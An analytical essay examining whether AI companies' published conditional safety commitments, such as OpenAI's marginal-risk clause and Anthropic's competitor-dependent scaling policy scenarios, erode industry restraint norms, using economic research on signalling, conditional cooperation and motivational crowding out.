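# Does announcing conditional restraint weaken AI safety norms?

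## What the clauses say and what critics fear

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they require before training or releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. Some frameworks make some of these commitments conditional on competitors, so that the developer holds back from a risky step only as long as its competitors' conduct meets a stated condition. Critics of this conditional restraint object that a company that announces when it will relax its safeguards teaches the rest of the industry to expect that. Defenders answer that stating the condition openly is more honest than making a promise the company would break under pressure, and that it may encourage rivals to show restraint too.

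The disputed clauses address situations like this one. A company has trained a model that can guide a person with ordinary scientific training through making a known biological weapon. The company's framework requires it to build filters against misuse and tighten its security before release, which will take its engineers four more months. In the second month, a rival releases an equally capable model without these protections. Anyone who wants the dangerous help can now get it from the rival, and customers are starting to move there too. The company's staff check their framework to see what it now allows them to do.

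### Safety frameworks under competition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fair example of what a developer promises. It covers three capability areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize that risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. Where it has not yet specified the safeguards for that threshold, it promises to halt further development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the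 company's leadership decides.

Safeguards take time and money, and a voluntary framework binds only the company that wrote it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argues that if one developer pauses to build protections while others press on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this had not yet happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he also holds that a careful company can lead others to improve, because recruits and customers reward responsible practices and competitors notice. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid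 slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators.

The drafters of a framework therefore have to decide what to write about the case in which others do not follow. If they write nothing, the promise is unconditional, but it is unclear whether the company would keep it. The companies discussed here chose to address the case explicitly.

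### Permission to lower safeguards

A relaxation clause lets a developer lower its safeguards after a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Early forms of it are nearly as old as the frameworks. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, suggested an escape clause for the case in which less careful developers rush ahead. In October 2024, Anthropic added a competitor clause to version 2 of its policy, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

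OpenAI spelled the idea out in April 2025, in a section headed "Marginal risk". The trigger is another frontier developer that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does so without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. Such an act, OpenAI reasons, could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can still achieve. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

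- it must be able to "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this;
- it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- it must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information that backs up the claim.

OpenAI says the last of these conditions is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Its announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats the four conditions in shorter form but mentions only a rival that releases a system, while the framework also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it.

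Some of the conditions are stronger than others. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has made a public acknowledgement. The test of overall risk is harder to police, because OpenAI applies it to itself and because it becomes easier to pass when the rival's release is more dangerous, since another model then adds less risk. The test turns the marginal-risk argument into a condition for release. That argument holds that a developer may proceed because its model adds little to the risk that rivals already create. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from undercutting it, but the minimum depends on the rival's own safeguards, so if the rival has none, almost any safeguard is enough.

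A rival's carelessness could also influence OpenAI's decisions without anyone invoking the relaxation clause. In the ordinary procedure for deciding whether safeguards suffice, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the baseline risk from other companies' deployments and public evidence of the safeguards those companies use. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to that step, and decisions influenced this way would not be included in a count of announced adjustments.

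### Anthropic's commitments related to competitors

Anthropic took a different course in February 2026. Its original policy had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 separated the plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic defended the change as realistic, but critics said it broke a promise.

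Anthropic also describes its earlier policy as aiming for acceptable levels of risk regardless of what other developers did. That description slightly oversimplifies the policy, because version 2 included the competitor clause. In 2026, the policy changed from a firm rule with an exception to a set of promises that apply only in specified circumstances.

Those circumstances stand in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. There are three.

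*Anthropic in the lead.* If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to get that argument, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

*Competitors have strong safety measures.* This case applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such models, or about to have them, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge it, and will delay until it can do so.

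The *general upleveling* clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a single competitor has significantly better protection than its own, and Anthropic could introduce the same protection at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

The last two are matching clauses, which commit a developer to meet rivals' safeguards when those are stronger than its own. In April 2026, Anthropic added to the policy that nothing in the appendix stops it from pausing in other cases. Consistent with this, it later voluntarily moved the start of a training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

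The first two scenarios depend largely on what "highly capable" means. Anthropic ties the phrase to the automation of AI research. The threshold is met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. For most of 2026 this seemed some way off, but on 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter analysis of the filing, Zinner (2026) points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and that a document from the day before had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not qualify. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"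 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's July models already met the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards no.

It is debatable whether an expectation of this kind amounts to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop." If it does, the only remaining question is what Anthropic can establish about its competitors. The wording may also change. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic is considering an update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models. Zinner was still working from version 3.4 in mid-November.

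### How the clauses differ

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Duty or permission | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: marginal risk | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Permission | Down, though not to the rival's level |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will; no competitor is close | Clear evidence | Duty to delay as needed while the lead lasts | Up |
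| Anthropic: competitors with strong safeguards | Every competitor at that level can show that it has contained the risk | Strong evidence | Duty to delay as needed | Up, at least to the competitors' level |
| Anthropic: general upleveling | One competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could afford to copy | Strong evidence | Duty to make an effort, without a duty to delay | Up |

Like OpenAI's clause, METR's escape clause and the competitor clause in version 2 of Anthropic's policy allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless.

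OpenAI needs proof about a rival before it may relax its safeguards, so doubt keeps them in place, whereas doubt leaves Anthropic free because its duty to delay begins only once it has proof. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The second scenario is especially vulnerable to this problem because it requires strong evidence about all competitors at the frontier, so one secretive company is enough to keep it from applying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software commentator's blog post, makes a similar complaint about an earlier slowdown pledge that depended on every rival, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That reading is hostile and omits the plans that Anthropic says it will carry out regardless, but it describes the logic of the condition accurately.

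Under OpenAI's clause, the company with the half-finished filters could release earlier with weaker protection if it confirmed the facts, said so publicly, judged the added risk negligible and kept stronger protection than its rival. Under Anthropic's policy, it could not do so without going back on its stated plans, because Anthropic lists its protections against this type of biological misuse among the measures it will maintain or improve, and Appendix A does not permit dropping them.

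The result changes if the dangerous model automates AI research. OpenAI's clause works as before, since self-improvement is one of its three areas. Anthropic, however, is no longer in the lead, because the rival is level with it, and it has no strong safeguards to match, because the rival's are weak, so no scenario in Appendix A of its policy applies. That leaves a list of planned security and monitoring measures and a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing".

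News reports tended to present this gap as a rule. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, for example, said the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Appendix A doesn't say this, but the duty to delay does lapse once Anthropic loses its lead, and a competitor could fairly draw the same conclusion from the policy. Still, OpenAI announced a circumstance in which it might step down, while Anthropic announced when its promise to wait would end. An argument against one of these commitments may not apply to the other, and the matching clauses need to be assessed separately from both.

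### Norms and the people who keep them

Critics worry less about any single release than about a shared standard across the industry. Such a standard could be a social norm or an unconditional professional norm. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. If those expectations change, so does the behaviour, even if nobody's private opinion of the rule has changed. An unconditional professional norm is a rule that members of a profession consider binding whatever competitors do. A surgeon, for example, sterilizes her instruments even if the hospital across town has stopped sterilizing its own.

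Defection here means proceeding without the safeguards that a shared standard calls for. Many people would never defect first but will once others have. They are conditional cooperators, people who contribute to a common good only if others do. A company whose leaders reason this way will behave much like a conditional cooperator.

It is unclear what type of norm, if any, AI safety frameworks have created. If developers already keep safeguards because they expect each other to, a published condition only describes how the norm works. But if some developers treated safeguards as a professional duty, the same condition may reduce them to a conditional commitment.

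### The objection and the defence

Critics tend to run together three causal claims that need separating, since each could be true while the others are false.

The signal claim concerns beliefs. A published condition is a form of norm expression, meaning that people learn from it how others are likely to behave and what they approve of. A company that says when it would relax its safeguards lowers everyone's estimate of how many companies will keep theirs. Suppose there are five developers, all with safeguards in place. The first will keep its safeguards whatever the others do, while the other four will keep theirs only if at least one, two, three and four other developers, respectively, do the same. Now the first publishes a clause that convinces the rest it will relax. The most demanding developer expects only three others to keep their safeguards, so it drops its own. That leaves the next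 with two where it needs three, and so on until only the first developer still has safeguards. If each of the four needed only two others, the same announcement would change nothing. The signal claim thus predicts that restraint will decline before any rival has defected, mainly among conditional cooperators, and that the decline will be larger when the announcement comes from a company that others had thought firm. The blogger thezvi expresses the worry in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

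According to the transaction claim, people in a company keep safeguards partly because they think it wrong not to, and a clause that ties safeguards to rivals' conduct makes that duty seem like one side of a bargain. Psychologists and economists call the general effect motivational crowding out, in which a moral or intrinsic motive weakens when someone attaches a price, a threat or a control to the act. If the claim is right, three things should follow that neither of the other two claims requires: restraint should decline even while every rival behaves well, staff should begin to discuss safeguards as a burden that others must share, and deleting the clause should not quickly restore the old attitude.

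According to the excuse claim, the clause makes it easier for a company to justify a step it already finds tempting, even if expectations and motives stay the same. The company can use a respectable version of the replacement excuse, the argument that an act is harmless because someone else would do it anyway. Thezvi mocks this reasoning as "they started it". If the claim is right, companies should cite rivals when they relax their commitments, interpret unclear evidence about those rivals in whatever way suits them, and do so more often where outsiders cannot check. Strict, verifiable conditions should reduce the effect, so OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation has a purpose beyond public relations.

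The defence from honesty is that a company under enough pressure will drop even an unconditional promise, so the only choice is whether the public learns of this beforehand. Even thezvi, who believes Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, thanks the company for admitting in advance what it would not do. If the defence is right, developers with unconditional pledges abandon them about as often as developers with conditional ones, but with less warning. The defence fails if a meaningful number would have kept the stricter promise because they had made it in public. The older policy was meant to bind Anthropic in this way, and a board member quoted by Semafor described the change as a move away from tying the company "to the mast".

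Some defenders argue that the clauses deter rivals from skipping safeguards. A developer that skips them gains most if the others stay slow, so a credible warning that they will not stay slow reduces the expected gain. Fewer developers should then defect first, provided that they read the clause, believe it and would be worse off after the others respond. OpenAI's threat is weak by this measure because the company says only that it "could adjust" and sets itself four conditions for doing so. Anthropic relies more on reassurance, in the hope that developers who can show one another that they take safety seriously will avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom. Critics who fear the signal and defenders who hope for deterrence disagree about how a competitor deciding whether to defect first would react to the clause.

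## What a published exception tells others to expect

A rival that reads a relaxation clause learns that the company has thought about lowering its safeguards and wants permission in advance. Critics think this does damage because rivals come to expect less restraint from the company, and perhaps from the whole industry, and then show less themselves. Economists have studied both how such clauses change expectations and how expectations change behavior, though mostly in contracts, couples and students rather than AI companies.

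### Why it matters who asks

People who ask for an exception are, on average, more likely to use it. A prenuptial agreement, which sets out how a couple will divide their property if they divorce, is an everyday example. It could help even a couple who expect to stay together, because nobody can rule out a divorce and a court battle is expensive. But many people hesitate to suggest one because of what their partner might conclude. In interviews H. Mahar reported in 2003, 60% of respondents considered it a bad signal when a partner proposed one.

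Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, formalized this reasoning. In her model, a principal has a characteristic, called a type, that the agent doesn't know. A contract is incomplete if it leaves some contingency open, and Spier shows that leaving one open can signal the principal's type when terms are costly to draft, or to verify or enforce later. With either kind of cost, hidden information produces more gaps in contracts than there would be if both sides knew everything.

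Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a prenuptial agreement costs $3,000 to draft and saves $50,000 in a divorce. Someone with a 5% risk of divorce expects to save only $2,500, so does not propose one. After the drafting cost, someone with a 10% risk expects to gain $2,000, and someone with a 40% risk expects to gain $17,000. If partners knew each other's risk, people at either of these higher risks would propose an agreement. But suppose partners cannot tell, and a proposal arouses suspicion that loses the proposer goodwill worth $5,000. The person with a 10% risk now does better not to propose, while the person with a 40% risk still proposes. Since only high-risk people propose, the suspicion is justified, and the person with a 10% risk gives up a useful agreement to avoid looking like them.

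*Missing Contracts*, a paper about prenuptial agreements, reaches a similar result. In its model, partners who value the marriage more go without an agreement and risk a costly divorce to show how much they value it. They face this risk because partners without a prior agreement also reject an amicable settlement later.

A safety framework without an exception puts a company in a comparable position. If a rival rushes ahead, the company has to hold back at great expense or publicly break its word. That prospect matters little to a company that would hold back anyway, so it can leave the exception out. A company that expects to relax has more reason to include it. The signal is weaker than in a marriage, though, because a company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did, whereas one spouse can't write a prenuptial agreement alone just before a divorce. A company might also omit the exception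 because it has no practical way to verify what its rivals are doing, which is the second of Spier's costs. In that case, the omission isn't evidence of the company's resolve.

A bad signal does not have to lead to a bad outcome. *Prenups*, a study of American divorce rates, finds that divorce decreased as a result of making prenuptial agreements reliably enforceable. It uses the spread of a model law, first proposed in 1983, that did this in 26 states and the District of Columbia. The study measures the effect of having the option, not how a particular partner reacts to a proposal, so it is compatible with the signalling model. But an agreement can evidently make a relationship more durable even if the request for it is unwelcome. An exception in a safety framework could likewise reduce trust in a company somewhat and still keep it from abandoning the framework.

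### How far belief should fall

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much an observer should infer from a relaxation clause. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose observers think half of all developers are steadfast, meaning they would keep their safeguards even if a rival dropped its own, and the other half are opportunists who would not. Suppose also that steadfast developers publish a relaxation clause 30% of the time, perhaps because their lawyers insist on it, and opportunists publish one 80% of the time.

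Out of 100 developers, 15 steadfast ones and 40 opportunists then publish a clause. An observer who sees a clause should lower the estimated chance that its author is steadfast from 50% to about 27% (15 in 55).

If a respected outside body recommends the clause and 70% of steadfast developers adopt it as good practice, the publishers include 35 steadfast developers and 40 opportunists, and belief falls only to about 47%. METR's early suggestion of an escape clause gave careful developers this kind of reason to adopt one. The wording also matters. METR wanted a company that used the exception to admit to its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and opportunists are reluctant to admit that. If only 60% of them adopted such a demanding clause, compared with 70% of steadfast developers, publishing it would raise belief slightly, to 54%.

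The effect also depends on what observers believed beforehand:

| Belief that the developer is steadfast, before | After it publishes a clause | After it publishes a clause that an outside body recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 27% | 47% |
| 95% | 88% | 94% |

A published exception reduces trust in a company most when observers were unsure whether it would defect. Observers who already expected it to defect have little trust left to lose, while those who think highly of the company keep most of their trust because they assume it had an innocent reason for the exception.

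The critics' argument also has a gap, because in these calculations the clause does not lower trust in the industry as a whole. Of the 45 developers in the first version that publish no clause, 35 are steadfast, so observers' belief that any one of them is steadfast rises from 50% to 78%. Trust in the companies that publish the clause falls, and the average across all 100 developers stays at 50%. For the shared standard to suffer, observers have to learn something about developers other than the one that published the clause. They might do so if more companies published clauses than they had expected, since they would then have to revise their starting estimate that half are steadfast. They might also assume that the company knows its competitors well and wrote the clause because it expects them to defect.

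### What a rule reveals about other people

Economists have tested the idea that people infer how others behave from the rules a well-informed person chooses. *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (Danilov and Sliwka, 2013) builds on Sliwka's 2007 model of pay, in which some employees are conformists who behave well if they believe most of their colleagues do. An employer knows more than a new employee about how the workforce behaves. If she offers a fixed wage without monitoring, conformists infer that few people shirk, and they work harder. If she introduces bonuses or close supervision, they infer the opposite and become more selfish. The fixed wage is a credible signal because an employer with a selfish workforce would lose a lot of money by offering it.

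Van der Weele's 2012 model has another mechanism, in which one person's effort is worth more when others make an effort too. Even someone with no wish to conform then has a practical reason to care what a rule reveals about everyone else. Both mechanisms could operate among AI developers, because safeguards at one company achieve less if a rival offers the same dangerous help without them.

In Danilov and Sliwka's main experiment, 120 participants, mostly students, took the roles of employers and employees. Each employer chose between a fixed wage of €5 and a bonus contract that paid €5 only if a project succeeded. The employee then chose an effort level between 0 and 100, which was also the percentage chance that the employer would earn €12. Effort cost the employee money and the employer could not observe it, so a purely selfish employee on the fixed wage would choose zero effort. Half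 of the employers chose a contract without extra information. The other half first saw what ten employees in an earlier session had done. Their employees knew that the employers had seen these figures but did not see them themselves.

Under the fixed wage, average effort was 35 with uninformed employers and 53 with informed ones. The payments were identical, so the difference must have come from what employees inferred from the choice. About a fifth of employees made almost no effort in either version, and the change came from people in the middle. Nearly a third of employees with uninformed employers made a small effort, between 3 and 34, but none with informed employers did. Effort under the bonus contract barely changed.

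A separate group of participants then guessed what an employer had seen before she chose. If she had chosen the fixed wage, they guessed that earlier employees had worked 13 points harder under the fixed wage than under the bonus contract. If she had chosen the bonus contract, they guessed that employees had worked 10 points harder under the bonus. People who knew of no informed choice also guessed that the bonus had produced more effort, by 17 points, and the difference between 10 and 17 could be due to chance. Participants already expected employers to choose bonuses, so they learned little when one did.

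A relaxation clause is closer to the bonus contract because it conveys bad news, for which the evidence is thinner. In a follow-up, Danilov and Sliwka used a game in which one player decides how many of 120 points to give up for a partner, who receives double. The partner can first impose a minimum of 10 points. Such a low minimum is useful mainly against people who would give almost nothing, so if a partner who knows how earlier players behaved imposes it, that suggests those players were not generous. Players gave 22 points on average when an uninformed partner imposed the minimum and 16 when an informed one did. The difference is only weakly significant, as the two versions had 60 and 56 participants, half of them in the giving role. In another version of the wage experiment, employers had to pay a fee to use the bonus contract. An informed employer who paid it had presumably seen a good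 deal of shirking, and in this version effort under the bonus contract was substantially lower with an informed employer than with an uninformed one.

In an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, which Danilov and Sliwka summarize, participants played two rounds of a game in which the lowest contribution determines how well the group does, much as the least careful AI developer may determine how much danger the public faces. In some groups, sanctions followed the first round whatever the players had done. In others, a participant who had watched the first round and stood to gain from good coordination imposed them. Players who had contributed a lot in the first round contributed less in the second when the sanctions came from the participant. They probably concluded that others had contributed little. If so, this news discouraged the most cooperative players, whose loss would weaken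 a safety norm most.

Unlike an employer setting a rule for someone else, a company that publishes a clause sets a rule for itself. Readers learn something about rivals from the clause only if they think the company drew on knowledge of those rivals when writing it. They could plausibly think this of a leading developer, which probably understands its competitors' intentions better than a new entrant or the public does. This is less plausible if they attribute the clause to legal caution or a standard template.

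The same reasoning explains why matching clauses give little evidence that rivals will be careful. The fixed wage persuaded employees because an employer would have regretted offering it if people were selfish. A company wouldn't regret promising to match careless rivals' safeguards, since it would never have to act on the promise. It could therefore make the promise whether it expected rivals to be careful or careless.

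### How lower expectations affect conduct

Pessimism about rivals does harm only if some developers base their own decisions on what they expect others to do. The critics' second step therefore requires conditional cooperators, and experiments have found many of them. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a joint project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, so a student who contributed *g* tokens earned 20 − *g* + 0.4 × (all contributions in the group). Contributing a token cost the student 0.6 tokens and was worth 1.6 to the group. Each student therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, although the group earned the most if everyone contributed all their tokens.

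The students then filled in a table with how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table could determine their actual payment, so they had reason to answer honestly. Half of the students were conditional cooperators who gave more as the others gave more. About 30% entered zero on every line. Another 14% gave more up to a point and then less. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average. From these answers, Fischbacher and colleagues predicted that contributions in a repeated game would spiral downwards, even with a majority willing to cooperate.

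Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested that prediction with 140 students. They classified 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders, and had everyone play ten rounds in groups that changed each round. Before learning each round's result, players stated how much they expected the others to give. Contributions began at around 8 of the 20 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round, with a decline in all six sessions. For each additional token that players expected from the others, they gave about two-thirds of a token more, even after the researchers controlled for the preferences stated in the table.

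This supports the critics, but the study's explanation of the decline supports them less. Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to separate the effects of expectations and preferences. When simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, and revised those expectations as the real students had, contributions stayed level. When the players instead followed the students' actual preferences, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Most people only partly matched what they expected others to give, so contributions fell, and people grew more pessimistic as they saw others giving less. The decline did not require a sudden loss of faith or any free riders, although free riders sped it up.

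A relaxation clause would lower expectations before anyone had behaved worse, and the experiment had no such early drop. The study's average preferences allow a rough estimate of the effect. On average, students gave 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for every token they expected from the others. Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects each round to resemble the last. If players begin by expecting 8 tokens, they give 4.4 in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 2.1 in the third. If an announcement first lowers their expectation to 6, they give 3.5, 2.4 and 2.0. Both groups end up at about 1.7, so the announcement brings the decline forward without making the final outcome worse. Real students revised their expectations more slowly, giving more than half the weight to their previous expectation, so an initial shock would probably last longer than in this calculation.

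Safeguards may change more abruptly than token contributions do. A student can give 3.5 tokens instead of 4.4, but a company either delays a release or goes ahead. A small change in expectations could therefore lead one company to drop its safeguard and the rest to follow, as in the example of the five developers. Whether this happens depends largely on how close each company already is to dropping its safeguard, which outsiders rarely know.

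The basic finding about conditional cooperators is robust. Thöni and Volk (*Conditional cooperation*, 2018) pooled 17 replications covering more than 7,000 individual observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, though free riding was also frequent. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni found about as many conditional cooperators as Fischbacher and colleagues had in Switzerland, but a different mix of the other types.

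The behavior of an AI company's chief executive is harder to predict. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports that most people who move second in a game change their strategy from one game to another. They are more likely to reward cooperation if they would gain little by defecting, and if defecting would do the first player more harm. A company racing to build a dominant product might gain a great deal by defecting, which makes conditional cooperation less likely. But its chief executive might also believe that careless development could kill thousands of people, which makes cooperation more likely. So the laboratory figure of about half cannot serve as an estimate for AI companies.

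### When rivals already expect defection

The clause has these effects only if it is news to observers. Executives who already doubt that one company can slow down alone, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to, will not be surprised to find the same doubt in a competitor's policy. In the table above, observers who begin at 5% lose only three percentage points.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's version 3.0, made much the same point on the day it appeared. Writing in a personal capacity, he considered whether the new policy sent a "race-to-the-bottom" signal. He does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a voluntary policy, so he sees limited harm in admitting it. He expects that a company that had promised to do so only to look good would abandon the promise as soon as it became hard to keep, and damage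 the credibility of safety policies. Regulators might infer from the change that companies do not intend to do alone what they recommend for everyone. Karnofsky replies that this message is "substantially true", and he did not want to keep bearing the daily burdens of the old policy to avoid sending it.

He also doubts that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by defecting although both would prefer mutual restraint. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. These companies resemble the students who entered zero on every line. If they are the rivals that matter, the clause cannot weaken their restraint, because they never intended to show any. But his argument covers only some companies, and the signal would weaken restraint among the others.

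Critics answer that a developer who honestly says it might relax its restraint can still end restraint that was working among the others. Karnofsky's own account suggests that many people did not expect this message from version 3.0. He concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was bound to pause alone, and he holds the company responsible for this. The message also came from a company that many had thought unusually firm.

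The episode also shows that a published exception can go almost unnoticed. Anthropic had always reserved the right in its policy to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and the policy's competitor clause had been public since October 2024. Yet many readers still took the policy as a binding promise, and the strong reaction came only when the company rewrote it and announced the change. Rivals can adjust only to clauses they have noticed, and a paragraph deep in a long document may have little effect on its own.

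Karnofsky also argues that a last-minute change might send a much worse signal than a considered revision. He fears that if Anthropic had kept the old policy and used its exception once the rules became inconvenient, other developers would have learned that they could scrap such commitments whenever they liked without alarming anyone. That seems right as far as it goes, because breaking a promise under pressure is stronger evidence that a company will give way than revising a policy early is.

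The comparison changes if the last-minute reversal might never happen. Suppose an early announcement lowers belief in a company from 50% to 27%, as in the first example, and a reversal under pressure would lower it to 5%. The early announcement is certain to lower belief by 23 percentage points, while waiting lowers it by 45 only if the reversal happens. On these invented figures, speaking early does less damage to expectations only if the chance of a later reversal is above roughly one half. Karnofsky evidently considers it higher. Critics who think the public promise might have held, or that the company might never have faced the choice, would put it lower. The threshold rises if the early announcement comes long before the decision, because rivals have more time to plan around it.

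## Whether conditions turn restraint into a transaction

A relaxation clause could weaken restraint even if nobody learned anything new about rivals from it, because a company's own staff might start to see safeguards as one side of a bargain rather than as a duty. Most research on this effect, known as motivational crowding out, concerns payments, fines and controls, so it may not apply to a clause that involves no money.

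### How an incentive can weaken a motive

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) begin *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a review of fifty experiments, with a story from the early 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling worked in the Executive Office of the President. Friday meetings at the White House often ran into the evening, and nobody objected when the chairman suggested continuing the next morning. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes ask whether this story is typical.

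Economists had usually assumed that an incentive simply adds to whatever moral motives people already have. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption, and they drop it. In their account, the total effect of an incentive is its direct effect on costs and benefits plus an indirect effect through people's motives. Suppose someone's moral motive to contribute to a common good has the strength λ₀ when there is no incentive. A payment of *s* for each unit contributed then changes the person's overall motivation by

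*s* + λ₀ × (λc + *s* × λm)

The first *s* is the direct effect. The term λc is the share of the moral motive that people gain or lose because an incentive exists, however small, and λm is the further change for each unit of payment. Crowding out makes λc, λm or both negative.

In an invented example, a person's moral motive is 10, and any payment, whatever its size, destroys 30% of it. A payment of 2 adds 2 and destroys 3, so total motivation falls from 10 to 9. A payment of 6 raises it to 13, but an economist who assumed separability would predict 16. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count both cases as crowding out and call the first, in which the payment backfires, "strong" crowding out. They warn that people often see an incentive work and wrongly conclude that it crowded nothing out.

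An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, which the review reanalyzes, provides the milder case. In it, 192 German students could contribute to a group project. Without a bonus, they contributed 37 units on average, while a selfish player would have contributed 25. A small bonus for the top contributor made no measurable difference. A large one raised the average to 53, but a selfish player would then have contributed 50, so the students' generosity beyond self-interest had fallen from 12 units to 3. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that having any bonus at all removed about a fifth of the students' generosity, and that each further unit of bonus raised contributions by about a quarter less than it should have.

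The formula also multiplies the loss by λ₀, so the loss is largest for people with strong moral motives and zero for people without any. Several experiments that measured participants' values separately found this pattern.

### Fines and payments

The best-known study of crowding out took place in ten private day-care centers in Haifa in 1998. The centers closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent came late. The contract mentioned no consequence for lateness. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centers announce a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

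Before the fine, the six centers averaged 8 late arrivals per center per week. While it was in force, they averaged 16. At the start of the seventeenth week the centers cancelled the fine without explanation, and over the last four weeks the average was 19. In the four centers that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 in the first four weeks to 8 in the last four.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot refute either. The first needs no moral motive. Before the fine, parents did not know what the center would do to people who were often late, and it might have excluded their child. From the fine, parents could infer that the worst they faced was a charge of 10 shekels. Lateness grew over several weeks, as it would if parents were testing this, and cancelling the fine gave them no reason to expect anything harsher. The second explanation is that parents had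 treated the teacher's extra time as a favor they should not exploit, and the fine made it a service they could buy. This explains why lateness rose, but explaining why it stayed high when the price went back to zero takes a further assumption, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

Both explanations have a counterpart inside an AI company. A manager who wants to weaken a safeguard may not know how colleagues and directors would react, and may fear for her career if she asks. She learns from a relaxation clause that the company has a procedure for such requests, which could embolden her even if her values stay the same. The commodity explanation matches the transaction claim, in which the safeguard comes to mean something different to her.

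In Haifa, lateness continued after the fine ended, which raises the question of whether deleting a clause would undo its effects. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish a change in how people read a situation, which ends when the situation does, from a lasting change in what they want. For example, they both ate more pasta after moving to Italy, but their tastes have changed only if they keep eating it after they return home. Behavior that outlasts an incentive therefore suggests a lasting change, but four weeks of observation is short, and the informational explanation also fits the Haifa results.

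The finding may also be fragile. Researchers later described the day-care problem, and a similar one about income tax, to online respondents. The respondents expected to misbehave less under a fine, and about as much as before once it ended. Their answers about an imaginary day-care center are weaker evidence than the behavior of real parents, but ten centers in one part of one city are still a narrow basis for a general law.

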